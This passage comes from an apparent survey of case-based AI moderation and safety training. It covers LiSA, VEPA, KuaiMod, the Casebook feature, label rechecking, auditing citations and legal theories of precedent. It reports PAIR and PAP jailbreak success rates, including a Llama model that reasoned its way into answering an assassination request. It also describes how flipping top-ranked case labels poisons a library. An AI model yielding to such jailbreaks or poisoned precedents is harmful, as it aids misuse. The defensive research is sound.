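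VEPA's team, which overlaps with LiSA's, tested both systems on records of AI agents' behaviour from three other benchmarks. On the actions to which VEPA's rules applied, VEPA reached an F1 score of 0.86 and LiSA 0.80. Limiting the comparison to these actions favours VEPA, but VEPA also did best on the full set when a language model judged the remaining actions. Updates turned 3.8% of VEPA's previously correct decisions into errors, compared with 8.5% of LiSA's.

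RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1995, scored 0.79 on the same records, almost as high as LiSA. It needed a language model to fill in the fields, and its updates made 12.7% of previously correct decisions wrong. Still, its score suggests that much of what these systems learn is fairly simple once someone has chosen the right fields.

The choice of fields is also VEPA's main limitation. If no field records whether a text is news reporting, feedback can't produce an exemption for news until someone adds that field. The language model that fills in the fields can also make mistakes that the checking program can't detect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the reports a rule is derived from also count as evidence for it, so the rule can look more reliable than it will be on new actions. LiSA has the same weakness.

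### A separate rule for each post

In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) trained a model to write a rule and a comparable case for each item of user content before giving a verdict. They don't keep a list of rules. They derived the training rules by comparing each item with similar ones. The system's average F1 score was 89.2, compared with 84.7 when the training rules came from each item alone. A pipeline that retrieved similar cases and had a separate model write a rule from them scored 86.9.

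Comparing cases therefore seems to produce better rules, but it is unclear whether the rules improve the verdicts. CARO, which both researchers helped to build, generates comparable cases without writing rules and had the same average score on a similar set of posts. The two systems use different base models, so this is only a rough comparison.

Experienced moderators preferred the comparison-based rule to the simpler one in 85% of pairs. But some of the comparison-based rules are more like verdicts on a single post. The one in the paper's main illustration begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination". Giving such rules to a different model raised its F1 score from 74.3 to 88.7, but the model may have just copied the verdicts.

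A rule written for one post also leaves the operator with nothing to edit when the policy changes. Mou and Wu acknowledge that a drastic change in standards may require retraining or new rules.

### Short rules with cases against long rules

Cases can also help train a chatbot's own refusals, rather than a classifier. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* with a method called Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment. It builds on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about detailed safety rules before they answer.

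The researchers first compared two prompts without training the model. One contained long rules covering 12 categories of harm. The other combined example cases with a few general instructions, such as considering social norms and the law. Both included an instruction to analyse the request before answering.

The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests that succeeded under two kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The version of PAP in this test uses misrepresentation to persuade the model.

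| Model and attack | No added prompt | Long rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PAP | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, PAP | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Short rules with cases did better than long rules in every row. But both prompts made the Llama models easier to attack than no prompt, except that short rules with cases made almost no difference for Llama-3-70B under PAP.

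A plausible reason is that neither Llama model was trained to reason before answering, so the analysis gave them more chances to go wrong. In one example, Llama-3-8B considered a request about assassination techniques, concluded that the long rules didn't forbid it and began to answer. Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, became safer with both prompts. All three models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may respond differently.

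The experiment also can't show that the cases caused the advantage. Jin and colleagues didn't test the short rules without cases, or the long rules with them, so the advantage may come simply from having fewer rules.

They then trained two of the models on about 500 harmful requests with written reasoning. For Llama-3-8B, PAIR attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time after training on reasoning from short rules with cases, compared with 38.0% after training on reasoning from long rules. For Deepthought-8B, the figures were nearly the same, at 78.6% and 79.9%.

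The final method uses reinforcement learning. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gets nothing for a bare refusal and gains a point for a refusal with reasons. Jin and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

| | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Deepthought-8B before | Deepthought-8B after |
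|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 44.4% | 20.4% | 84.0% | 76.2% |
| PAP attacks that succeed | 19.4% | 8.1% | 48.7% | 23.0% |
| Safe requests answered | 88.0% | 89.1% | 88.8% | 91.2% |

These are good results, since training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. But cases alone don't seem to have prevented this. Ordinary fine-tuning on the case-based reasoning lowered the share of safe requests answered to 85.2% for Llama and 86.6% for Deepthought, and only the later methods raised it again. Jin and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to reasoning from long rules, and that combination might have worked about as well.

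### KuaiMod: new categories from cases that don't fit

KuaiMod, Kuaishou's system for moderating users' videos, also learns from cases through daily retraining. Lu and colleagues at Kuaishou compare it to common law, in which courts follow earlier decisions. The comparison is slightly overstated, because KuaiMod started with 15 types of violation taken from the company's written guidelines.

Cases have since expanded that list to more than 100 labels. When annotators decide that a video breaks the rules but fits no existing label, a large model suggests a new one. Staff review the suggestions before adding any to the list. This seems a sensible way to track new harms, although it depends on annotators recognising that a video is harmful. A new label only names a type of violation, so someone still has to decide which videos it covers.

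KuaiMod's training data includes reasons as well as labels. The large model generates an explanation for each video's label, people correct faulty explanations, and a smaller model learns to generate a similar analysis before its verdict. Leaving out the explanations lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%. The daily examples include videos that users disliked but reviewers found acceptable. The explanations for these videos cover what might upset viewers and why it doesn't break the rules. Much like LiSA's local rules, they mark exceptions close to forbidden content.

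The 92.4% comes from a benchmark of 1,000 videos, 422 of them harmful. The best competitor trained on the same examples scored 82.3%, and GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 76.2%. KuaiMod caught 84.6% of the harmful videos.

Borderline videos are probably rare in this benchmark. The acceptable videos had no user reports and almost no dislikes, while the harmful videos had unusually many reports, dislikes or negative comments. The researchers kept only videos on which the annotators agreed. The benchmark uses the original 15 violation types, so it doesn't measure how accurately KuaiMod applies the longer list.

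In live trials, KuaiMod cut user reports by about 20%. It checked only videos that users had already reported more than five times, and the apps stopped promoting those it classified as harmful. The trials compared the apps with and without KuaiMod, so they didn't measure how much the daily updates contributed to the drop.

### What is lost when cases become rules

The systems differ in what they turn cases into, which determines how an operator can change a verdict later:

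| System | What the cases become | How the operator changes a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LiSA | Written rules, which the model can read alongside cases | Deletes or rewrites a rule and removes the reports behind it |
| VEPA | Conditions that a program applies | Edits a condition, if the fields allow it |
| Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment | Habits of reasoning in the model's weights | Trains the model again |
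| KuaiMod | Training examples and new category labels | Labels new examples and retrains |

A written rule has advantages over the cases it came from. An operator can read it in seconds, and correcting one sentence can change how thousands of items are classified. It also leaves out the facts of past cases, so it may avoid the tendency to judge a borderline request more strictly after seeing strong ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

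Turning cases into rules can lose important details. Suppose users report that a chatbot wrongly gave betting tips and wrongly linked to a casino that skips age checks. A model might summarise these reports as "don't help people gamble". That rule would also block an explanation of how bookmakers set odds, which the policy allows. In a case library, a safe case about odds would keep similar explanations from being blocked. LiSA is especially prone to this kind of error because users report only mistakes. If the chatbot has always handled questions about odds correctly, the reports used to write the rules won't include any. VEPA reduces the risk by testing each proposed rule against decisions the system already gets right.

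Training on cases can preserve more detail than a one-sentence rule, but it has the usual drawbacks of keeping a policy in a model's weights. KuaiMod's written analysis helps reviewers understand a verdict, but it doesn't identify the past cases that led to it. Case law grounding does identify them, because the decider consults the original cases for each decision.

Rules, like a case library, help little with an attack that is new in form. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that such an attack matches none of the accumulated rules. This argument seems right, although Sangfor has an interest in it because its own guardrail relies on retraining.

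An operator with a modest number of reports will probably do best by using rules for common situations and keeping the original cases, including ones that the classifier already judges correctly. The operator can then use the cases to decide exceptions, and to rewrite a rule if it turns out to be too broad or the policy changes.

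## Keeping a case library consistent and open to audit

Stored cases need correct labels, whether they decide every verdict or only the exceptions to a rule. Keeping the labels correct gets harder as the library grows, because many people add cases over months or years, often under different versions of the policy. The Casebook, a feature of the moderation service Moderation API, is a useful example because it has procedures for several of these problems. It handles user content, not AI outputs, and its documentation explains how it works but gives no accuracy figures.

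### How the Casebook creates and applies cases

According to Moderation API's *Casebook*, a reviewer's decision to allow or reject an item automatically becomes a case, but an automated decision does not. This restriction is sensible, because otherwise the system's mistakes would be used as evidence for later decisions. Reviewers can also add cases by hand, and an operator can import the last 90 days of review decisions or a file of decisions from another tool.

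Each case contains the content, the verdict (allow or reject), the channel, the reviewer, the date and the number of later items it has been used to decide. It also lists what the operator's policies flagged the content for, such as spam. The documentation doesn't mention a field for the reviewer's reason or the policy version. If the operator keeps a log of policy changes, an auditor could work out the version from the date, but would still have to guess at the reason.

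A new item that exactly repeats a stored case gets the same verdict. Other items get a verdict from stored cases only if several are very similar and enough of those agree, as Moderation API's *How the casebook rules* explains. The rule for exact repeats saves a lot of work on spam, but one careless decision can be applied to every later copy without review. An operator could catch such mistakes by sending a small random share of the copies to a reviewer.

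A case counts only towards items with the same flag, so a rejection for spam has no effect on an item that the policies flagged for something else. The Casebook abstains and leaves the item to a person on any of six grounds:

- No stored case is similar to the item.
- Some cases are similar, but none is close enough to count.
- The close cases agree, but there are too few of them.
- The close cases disagree.
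- The item resembles allowed cases but has a flag that they didn't have.
- The item resembles rejected cases but lacks the flag that led to their rejection.

The flags catch differences that an embedding can miss. Suppose reviewers rejected an advertisement because it contained a phone number, and the seller resubmits it without the number. The two versions have almost the same embedding, but the new one no longer has the flag, so a person reviews it. This works only if the policies flag items correctly.

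The Casebook requires more evidence to allow something the policies flagged than to reject something they allowed. This default is cautious, but it makes the library, like Class-RAG's, better at tightening a policy than at loosening one.

When similar cases have opposite verdicts, Moderation API's Casebook applies neither verdict to new items like them until somebody resolves the disagreement. According to *Managing your casebook*, a reviewer can choose one verdict for the whole group, in which case cases with the other verdict stop counting, or keep both. If both stay, an exact repeat of a case gets that case's verdict, and other similar items still go to a person. Withholding a verdict is safer than applying the majority verdict, though a library with many unresolved disagreements would save reviewers little work.

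### Where contradictions come from

People who apply the same rules often disagree. In the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 13.5% of moderation actions belonged to disputed cases. A dispute appears in the logs only when a second moderator acts, so this figure doesn't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every comment.

Bots cause many of the disputes. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched "tren". At least one bot took part in 46% of the disputed actions. Alipour and colleagues also report that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. This is hard to reconcile with the 46% figure, but both figures support the Casebook's rule that only people create cases.

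Based on the 46% figure, disputes involving only people still account for about 7% of all actions. Moderators who reversed another person's decision had, on average, 51 more days of moderating experience than that person. The later verdict is therefore probably the better one to store, although the difference in experience is small.

The text alone may not be enough to settle some of these disputes. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a comment and the community's rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. On disputes between people, the best model's F1 score was about 0.51, roughly what guessing would achieve on a test split evenly between the two verdicts. It scored only 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. A library that stores only the text is probably not enough to settle such disputes either.

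Contradictions also arise when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose reviewers correctly allowed betting tips in March, the operator banned them in April, and reviewers then rejected them in May. Importing the last 90 days of decisions at the end of May would add both verdicts to the library.

Other contradictions are labelling errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined were wrong.

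Finally, two cases can look alike only because the record omits what distinguished them, a problem that *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) describes. For example, the same flattering reply can be correctly labelled safe for an adult and unsafe for a child. Relabelling either case would make a correct label wrong, so the operator has to add the user's age instead. But when moderators honestly disagree, the policy probably needs clarifying. It therefore helps to find out how a contradiction arose before changing any labels.

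### What consistency means

Near-copies with opposite labels are easy to recognise as contradictory, but legal theory defines consistency more broadly. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* sets out and extends the philosopher John Horty's model of precedent, in which a case consists of its facts, its verdict and the reason for the verdict. Each relevant fact, called a factor, favours one side. The reason is the set of factors that the decision-maker considered sufficient for the verdict.

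Every case then implies a ranking, because its reason outweighed whatever factors on the other side were present. Let X be the facts of case c and R its reason. If U is a set of factors for the losing side and V a set for the winning side, the case ranks V above U, written U <_c V, when

U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

A case ranks V above U if all of U was present in the case and V contains every factor in the reason. A library is inconsistent if one case ranks V above U and another ranks U above V.

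Here is Canavotto's example, with factors from moderation in place of the abstract ones:

| Case | Factors for blocking | Factors for allowing | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | graphic violence, mocks the victims | news report | block | graphic violence |
| 2 | graphic violence | news report, warning to readers | allow | news report |

In case 1, graphic violence outweighs news reporting, but in case 2, news reporting outweighs graphic violence. The library is inconsistent even though the items differ and both verdicts may be right. Suppose the reviewer allowed the item in case 2 because it was a news report with a warning, but recorded only that it was a news report. Adding the warning to the recorded reason removes the contradiction without changing either label, because graphic violence then outweighs news reporting alone but not news reporting with a warning.

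A program can check whether a case library is consistent. Two cases with opposite verdicts conflict when each one's reason appears among the other's facts. For 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe cases, the check takes 400 million simple comparisons, which a computer can manage. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take over a trillion comparisons with only 20 factors on each side.

If nobody recorded the reasons, the program can treat all the factors on the winning side as the reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that this gives what Horty calls the result model. With this model, the program finds fewer contradictions than it would with recorded reasons, and none between cases 1 and 2, but still more than a search for near-copies would find.

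Suppose moderators blocked a graphic news report that carried a warning, but allowed one that had no warning and mocked the victims. These decisions conflict over a third graphic report that has no warning and doesn't mock anyone. Moderators must block it to be consistent with the first decision, since it has less in its favour than the blocked report, but must allow it to be consistent with the second, since it has less against it than the allowed report. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example with the same structure. A nearest-neighbour check might never compare the two conflicting reports, because they could concern different events and share little wording. Near-copies with opposite labels are the simplest violation, since the two items have no relevant differences.

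A large library will probably never be fully consistent, and Horty's original rule gives no guidance once it isn't. Canavotto therefore studies a weaker requirement that Horty suggested, that a new decision must not add an inconsistency, and proves that at least one combination of verdict and reason always meets it. Suppose a new item has all four factors from the table. Given cases 1 and 2 as first recorded, a reviewer may block the item for the violence and the mockery together, or allow it as a news report with a warning, but may not allow it merely because it is a news report.

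Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case, much as many reviewers do when they fill a library. Horty's model is difficult to apply because somebody has to list the factors in each case. A language model could do this, as one does for VEPA's fields, but its mistakes would create false contradictions and hide real ones. Consistent labels can also be wrong, since a library in which every case is labelled unsafe contains no contradictions.

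### A maintenance routine

Each case should include the reason for its label and the version of the policy someone last checked it against. After a policy change, the operator can then list every case nobody has checked against the new version. Courts also use dates and rank to settle conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024), for example, discards a case if the court ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. An operator could likewise discard a case if the reviewer applied an outdated policy.

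The next step is to compare each case's label with those of its nearest neighbours and have people review any case whose label differs from most of its neighbours' labels. A language model can help decide which to review first. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, when models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. Since up to a third of these judgements were mistaken, a person should make any correction. Comparing neighbours also can't detect a group of cases that are all wrong in the same way, which a policy change tends to leave behind, so each case also needs a record of the policy version it was labelled under.

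Deleting redundant cases takes more care. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) studies programs that solve problems by adapting stored solutions, and sorts the cases by how deleting them would affect which problems the program can solve. A case is pivotal if no other stored case could solve the problem it contains. A case is auxiliary if a neighbouring case can solve everything it can and more. Spanning cases link areas that other cases already cover, and support cases come in groups whose members all cover the same problems. Smyth and Keane delete auxiliary cases first, then members of the largest support groups, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort.

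They tested this on a program that valued homes, with a library limited to 75 cases and 160 new problems. The program could still solve every problem when it deleted cases in this order. It solved 86% with random deletion and 80% when it deleted the cases that had saved it the least time, a measure based partly on how often it used each case. An operator shouldn't delete a case from the Casebook just because it has decided few items, since it may be the only example of a rare harm.

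This method needs some changes for a moderation library. Pivotal and mislabelled cases can look the same because both may have neighbours with the opposite label, so a person should check an isolated case before it is deleted. Smyth and Keane also assume that the stored cases are a fair sample of future problems, which fails when a new harm appears. Leake and Wilson (2000) add in *Remembering Why to Remember* that a compact library that covers every problem may still perform badly if some problems are much more common than others. A vote among 16 cases also needs several relevant cases near each item, so keeping only one case per area would reduce accuracy.

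A few near-copies do little damage. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, CaseLaw's F1 score fell by two points when a quarter of the cases belonged to clusters of near-copies, and by 7.5 points when half did. An operator can therefore concentrate on the largest clusters.

After every edit, the operator should rerun a fixed set of labelled items that aren't in the library and look at which verdicts changed. Suppose a ban on betting tips changes 40 verdicts out of 1,000, and 31 of those items are betting tips. The other nine may be side effects, which might not show up in a single accuracy figure. After a policy change, people have to review the test items' labels, or the test will count correct new verdicts as errors. If a language model gives the verdicts, some will change between identical runs, so the operator should run the set twice before making the edit to see how many.

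If an edit turns out badly, the operator needs to be able to restore the previous version of the library. That version has to include the encoder and any similarity thresholds as well as the cases, because a different encoder can give an item different neighbours. Restoring it changes only future verdicts. Deleting a case from the Casebook also leaves past verdicts in place, although the Casebook first shows how many were based on that case. To correct past mistakes, the operator needs a log of which items received verdicts based on each case.

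### Rechecking labels and limiting who can change them

Yao and colleagues tested an automatic repair for wrong labels, using requests for refunds and insurance payments. They built a store of 468 cases and reversed up to half of the labels. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then decided 34 borderline requests, each with three retrieved cases. In the repaired versions, a model first decided each retrieved case again from its facts and the written policy, without being given the stored label, and DeepSeek received the new label instead. Either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 did this check, each in a full version and a cheaper one that checked only some cases separately.

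The target, set in advance, was for rechecking to remove at least 70% of the shift in decisions caused by wrong labels when a quarter of the labels were reversed at random. Rechecking removed only 31% to 50%, and all four estimates were so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero.

That measure also counts the checking model's own mistakes, which stay the same however many stored labels are wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which covers only the shift in decisions toward the reversed labels, in percentage points. In the "targeted" column, they reversed the labels of the cases that the search ranked highest.

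| What DeepSeek saw | 25% reversed at random | 25% reversed, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored labels and an instruction to work out each decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Cases without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Rechecked labels (range of four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

By this measure, rechecking repaired most of the damage. Leaving out the labels worked about as well against random errors and needs no extra model calls. However, the researchers added this measure after missing their target, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they planned.

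Rechecking also introduced errors. When every stored label was correct, decisions based on rechecked labels differed from those based on stored labels 22% to 30% of the time, while repeating the run changed about 15% of decisions. The increase over that 15% was clear for only one of the four versions, so the harm may be small, but rechecking can't improve labels that are already right. The test probably also favoured DeepSeek as the checking model, because DeepSeek had already confirmed many of the stored labels.

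A more basic objection to replacing labels automatically is that the model's reading of the policy then overrides people's past verdicts, so the library stops recording any judgement that the written policy doesn't spell out. It seems better to run the check in advance and ask a person to decide the cases where the model disagrees with the stored label.

The experiment is also a strong reason to control who can write to the library. Reversing the highest-ranked 10% of the labels, about 47 cases, moved decisions by 53 points, while reversing a random half of all the labels moved them by 30. An attacker would have to know which cases the search is likely to retrieve, but a reviewer or contractor with access to the library could learn this from a few searches.

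One safeguard is to keep new cases out of the library until someone has checked them. In the procedure Lu and colleagues describe for CaseLaw, cases from daily operation go into a separate store that the classifier doesn't search. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch enters the library only if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. The sample size affects how precise this check is. If moderators agree with 95 labels out of 100, the true agreement rate for the batch could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The remaining errors may also be concentrated in one kind of post, since a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar items.

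The Casebook has no such waiting period for review decisions, so any reviewer can create a precedent alone. Its import tool can also apply one verdict to every row of a file. An operator could reasonably require a second person to approve imports, changes to existing labels, and any case that has already been used to decide many items.

### What a cited case proves

In a plain vote, the retrieved cases determine the verdict, so anyone who has their labels, their similarities and any thresholds the system uses can recount the vote and get the same answer. The reasons stored with the cases don't affect the vote, and CaseLaw keeps them only for auditors. A stored reason explains why someone gave an old case its label, and it may not be a good reason for the new verdict. The count also doesn't explain why the encoder placed these cases closest to the item.

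A citation from a language model is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG on examples in which the citation comes after the label. Llama-3-70B wrote these citations after receiving the correct label, so they justify an answer it already had. In use, Class-RAG outputs only the label. Even if an operator let it continue, the citation couldn't have influenced the label, because the model would have produced the label first.

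Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the retrieved examples and explanations make Class-RAG's decisions only partly interpretable, although the researchers describe the decisions as interpretable. An operator can show a user the four cases the model read, but when the researchers reversed every label in the library, about 88% of the unsafe prompts kept their verdict. The labels on the retrieved cases evidently didn't decide those verdicts, so it would be misleading to present the cases as the grounds for blocking.

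A model can also give a reason that doesn't mention the cases that influenced it. In the main experiment by Yao and colleagues, the precedents' labels strongly affected DeepSeek's decisions, yet only 48 of the 2,340 reasons it gave quoted a detail found only in the precedents. (The prompt asked DeepSeek to cite the written criteria, which probably explains part of this.)

### Auditing by removing and relabelling cases

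An auditor can find out more reliably whether a case affected a verdict by changing the case and running the classifier again. If the verdict comes from a vote, the auditor can calculate the result instead. If ten of 16 cases are labelled unsafe and six safe, relabelling two of the ten would produce a tie and relabelling three would reverse the verdict, so no single case is decisive. A verdict that depends on one label is worth rechecking, especially if only one reviewer checked that label.

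To check whether a language model's verdicts depend on the cases it cites, an auditor needs to compare its verdicts with and without those cases. A reasonable test would rerun 200 past verdicts three times, once with the same retrieved cases, once without the cited case, and once without a retrieved case that the model didn't cite. Suppose six verdicts change when the cases stay the same, 40 when the cited case is removed, and 38 when the uncited case is removed. The retrieved cases clearly influence the verdicts, but the citations don't identify which cases matter.

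The auditor should also try reversing the cited case's label. This can give a different result from removing the case, because the model's output may depend on the case's facts but not its label, or almost entirely on its label. If the library contains near-copies of the cited case, removing only one may change nothing because another takes its place, so the auditor should remove or relabel the whole group.

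Results for safe and unsafe verdicts should be reported separately. Reversing Class-RAG's labels had very different effects on safe and unsafe prompts, but the overall figure, about 54% of verdicts changed, would suggest a moderate influence on its own.

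## Whether past cases can guide decisions without a rule

Even consistently labelled examples can lead a classifier to mislabel a new item, because a label doesn't show which features of a case justified it. Philosophers and legal scholars have long argued about whether past decisions can guide a new one by themselves, or only with a rule that identifies the relevant features. Their examples are court cases and everyday objects, but the arguments apply fairly directly to a classifier that works by similarity.

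### Any two things are alike

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, written in the early 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until somebody says in what respect.

One of the arguments is a count. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so that redness is just the class of red things. Two things share a property when some class contains both. In a world of n things, each of the other n − 2 can be in or out of such a class, so any two things share exactly

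2^(n − 2)

properties. In a world of five things, every pair shares eight, and nothing is more similar to one thing than to another. The obvious objection is that most of these classes are arbitrary collections that nobody would call properties. But anyone who leaves them out has to decide which properties matter, and that is Goodman's point.

Goodman also gives a more practical example with three glasses. The first two hold colourless liquids and the third a bright red one, so the first two look most alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

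Moderation has the same problem. Suppose a chatbot writes three texts about one poison, which an encoder may place close together because they share so much vocabulary:

| | First-aid answer | Poisoning plan | Crime novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the poison and its symptoms | yes | yes | yes |
| Describes someone giving it secretly | no | yes | yes |
| Explains how to obtain and use a deadly dose | no | yes | no |
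| Tells a story | no | no | yes |

Each pair of texts agrees on exactly two of the four rows, so the operator has to weight the rows to decide which two texts belong together. Counting the third row three times as much as each of the others suits a policy against practical help with violence. The first-aid answer and the novel then agree on 4/6 of the total weight, and the other pairs on 2/6. A service for young children that forbids any depiction of murder would be better suited by giving the triple weight to the second row, in which case the plan and the novel agree on 4/6.

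Goodman considered weighting by importance but rejected it as a foundation for philosophy because importance varies with context and interests. This is less of a problem for an operator, who can choose weights to fit a particular purpose, but those weights then come from the policy rather than from the three texts.

A group of similar cases may not have one feature in common. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. There may therefore be no rule behind a cluster of unsafe cases for a reviewer to find.

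### The sceptics: intuition or a hidden rule

The legal scholar Larry Alexander uses this to argue against reasoning by analogy. In *The Banality of Legal Reasoning* (1998), he argues that a court that calls a new case more like one precedent than another needs a norm that determines which likenesses count. If the court has such a norm, it can apply it directly to the new case, and the comparison adds nothing. If it has none, it can only claim to see the likeness. Alexander and Emily Sherwin later called decisions by analogy "purely intuitive and therefore unreasoned and unconstrained", according to Priel's review of their book *Demystifying Legal Reasoning*. In their *Advanced Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, they argue that judges have only two methods, deduction from rules and open-ended moral, practical and empirical reasoning.

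*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) discusses a 1914 case in which a California court held the owner of a lift to the same high standard of care as a railway. A commentator found the analogy "evident" because passengers in both entrust their lives to whoever operates the vehicle. But lifts and railways also differ in many ways, and the likeness counts only for someone who already accepts the rule that people in control of others' safety should take special care.

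Alexander adds that precedents can be wrong, and imagines a zoologist who takes over a half-finished classification. The predecessor listed flounder, mackerel, whale sharks, whales and porpoises as fish, and elephants, pigs, kangaroos and bats as mammals. The new zoologist must accept this list and classify a seal, which resembles a porpoise in some ways and a bat in others. The list gives no sound basis for choosing. The results will probably also depend on which animals come next.

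This can happen in a case library too. Suppose a classifier copies the label of the single nearest case, and the operator stores every verdict as a new case. If the seal arrives first, its nearest case is the porpoise, so it is labelled a fish. A sea otter then looks most like the seal and is also labelled a fish, and river otters and beavers may follow. If a bear arrives first, it looks most like the pig and is labelled a mammal. Raccoons, beavers, otters and finally the seal may then be labelled mammals too. The seal's label can therefore depend on the order in which the animals arrive, even when the animals and the starting list are the same.

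Unlike Alexander's zoologist, an operator can relabel the porpoise. But somebody must first realise that the label is wrong, which requires knowing what makes an animal a mammal. Alexander's *Bad Beginnings* draws much the same contrast between precedent and ordinary moral reasoning. When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, a moral reasoner can revise either one, whereas a court that reasons by analogy must treat earlier decisions as fixed. Editing a library of examples is closer to moral reasoning, provided that the editors have principles to guide their revisions.

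The sceptics' charge of unconstrained intuition does not hold for a classifier that takes a plain vote among retrieved examples, because it gives the same verdict each time for the same item and library. Their charge that the classifier follows a hidden rule is much stronger.

### Where the hidden choices are

The most important choice is in the encoder, because its training determines which differences move two items apart. Developers usually train it on general text, without any particular policy in mind. Goodman noted that psychologists' maps of how alike colours or sounds seem to people create a standard of similarity at least as much as they record one. A cosine similarity of 0.91 between two texts deserves the same caution, because it depends on what the encoder learned to treat as alike.

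If the system summarises items first, the extractor also selects which facts to include. Alexander points out that later judges know a precedent only through the earlier court's account of it, which includes the facts that court thought relevant. CaseLaw's summaries have the same limitation.

The thresholds determine how similar a past case must be to count. The labellers' choice is the most visible, and CaseLaw's moderators worked from written exemptions, so part of the rule in that experiment was explicit.

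Past cases can guide decisions even if nobody states every relevant feature. If the encoder separates poisoning plans from first-aid answers even slightly, and the library has many examples of both, the examples nearest a new plan will usually be other plans. Their labels can then be used to classify it without a written rule. But the encoder has to capture the relevant difference, and a policy change can depend on a difference that it doesn't capture.

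Suppose a chatbot may quote lyrics only from music publishers that have given it a licence. One publisher, which owns a fifth of the songs in the library, withdraws its licence, and the operator correctly relabels every stored quotation from those songs as unsafe. The encoder arranges lyrics by theme and wording, which don't reveal who owns them. If the publishers' songs are evenly mixed, each of the five cases nearest to a song outside the library has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, whoever owns the new song. The probability that at least three of the five are unsafe is

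10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

The vote would therefore block only about 6% of the newly forbidden songs, along with 6% of the permitted ones. Adding more songs to the library wouldn't help. The operator needs to look up the publisher, and then a one-line rule is enough. A policy-reading classifier would also need the publisher's name, but it wouldn't need examples.

### The defence: agreement on cases first

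Defenders of analogy reply that people often recognise which cases belong together before they can say why. Schauer and Spellman describe the account that the legal scholar Edward Levi made standard, which begins with someone seeing a similarity between cases. Levi also thought lawyers and judges have considerable freedom to choose which similarities to stress.

One of Levi's main examples is a 1916 New York lawsuit against Buick over a defective car wheel. The buyer had no contract with Buick, the manufacturer. Earlier courts had allowed such claims over mislabelled poison, hair wash, a coffee urn and a scaffold, but not over a carriage, a circular saw or an oil lamp. The court allowed this one because a carelessly made car was likely to endanger people. After that decision, as Schauer and Spellman point out, a lawyer can ask whether contaminated tinned artichokes are like cars in that respect.

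This example supports both sides. The decisions on poison and coffee urns came before the court's broader explanation and helped the court reach it. But once the court had named danger as the test, that test determined which products were alike. A library might help an operator in the same way, by revealing a distinction that the written policy should state.

The best-known defence is Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on a result and on a narrow reason for it. Two reviewers may disagree about whether free expression matters more than preventing harm, but both would probably allow the crime novel and block the poisoning plan, because only the plan would help somebody commit murder.

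This describes well how reviewers can fill a library together, and it supports storing reasons as well as labels, since Sunstein's agreements include both. It is also closer to the sceptics' view than it seems. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) divides the process into five steps. The fourth, which he calls the crucial and most difficult one, is to find a principle or rule that explains the treatment of the first case. Sunstein and Alexander therefore agree that something has to connect the cases. They disagree mainly about whether finding a narrow principle by comparing cases is a distinct way of reasoning.

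In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the philosopher Grant Lamond raises a difficulty for the view that a precedent simply lays down a rule. He explains that later courts can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because of some further fact. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. A later court may let a recipient keep such a gift if they relied on it to their disadvantage, for example by using it as security for a loan. The later ruling must keep all the conditions of the earlier one, add to them, and still support the earlier result.

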